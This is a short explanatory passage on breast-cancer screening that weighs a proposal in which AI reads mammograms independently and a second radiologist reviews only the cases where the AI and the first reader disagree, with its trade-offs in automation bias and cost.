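The first reader does not have to see the software's output. Patterson and Kunar describe a proposal by Ng and colleagues in which the AI reads each case separately and a second person reads only the cases where the AI and the first reader disagree. The AI's marks then could not narrow the first reader's search or reassure them about a doubtful shadow. However, the first reader would lose any help that correct marks can give, and the service would have to pay for a second reading of every disagreement. The AI could also still sway the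 second reader. When the first reader had recalled a woman whom the AI had cleared, the second reader would have to judge the mammogram without treating the AI's verdict as a reason not to recall her.
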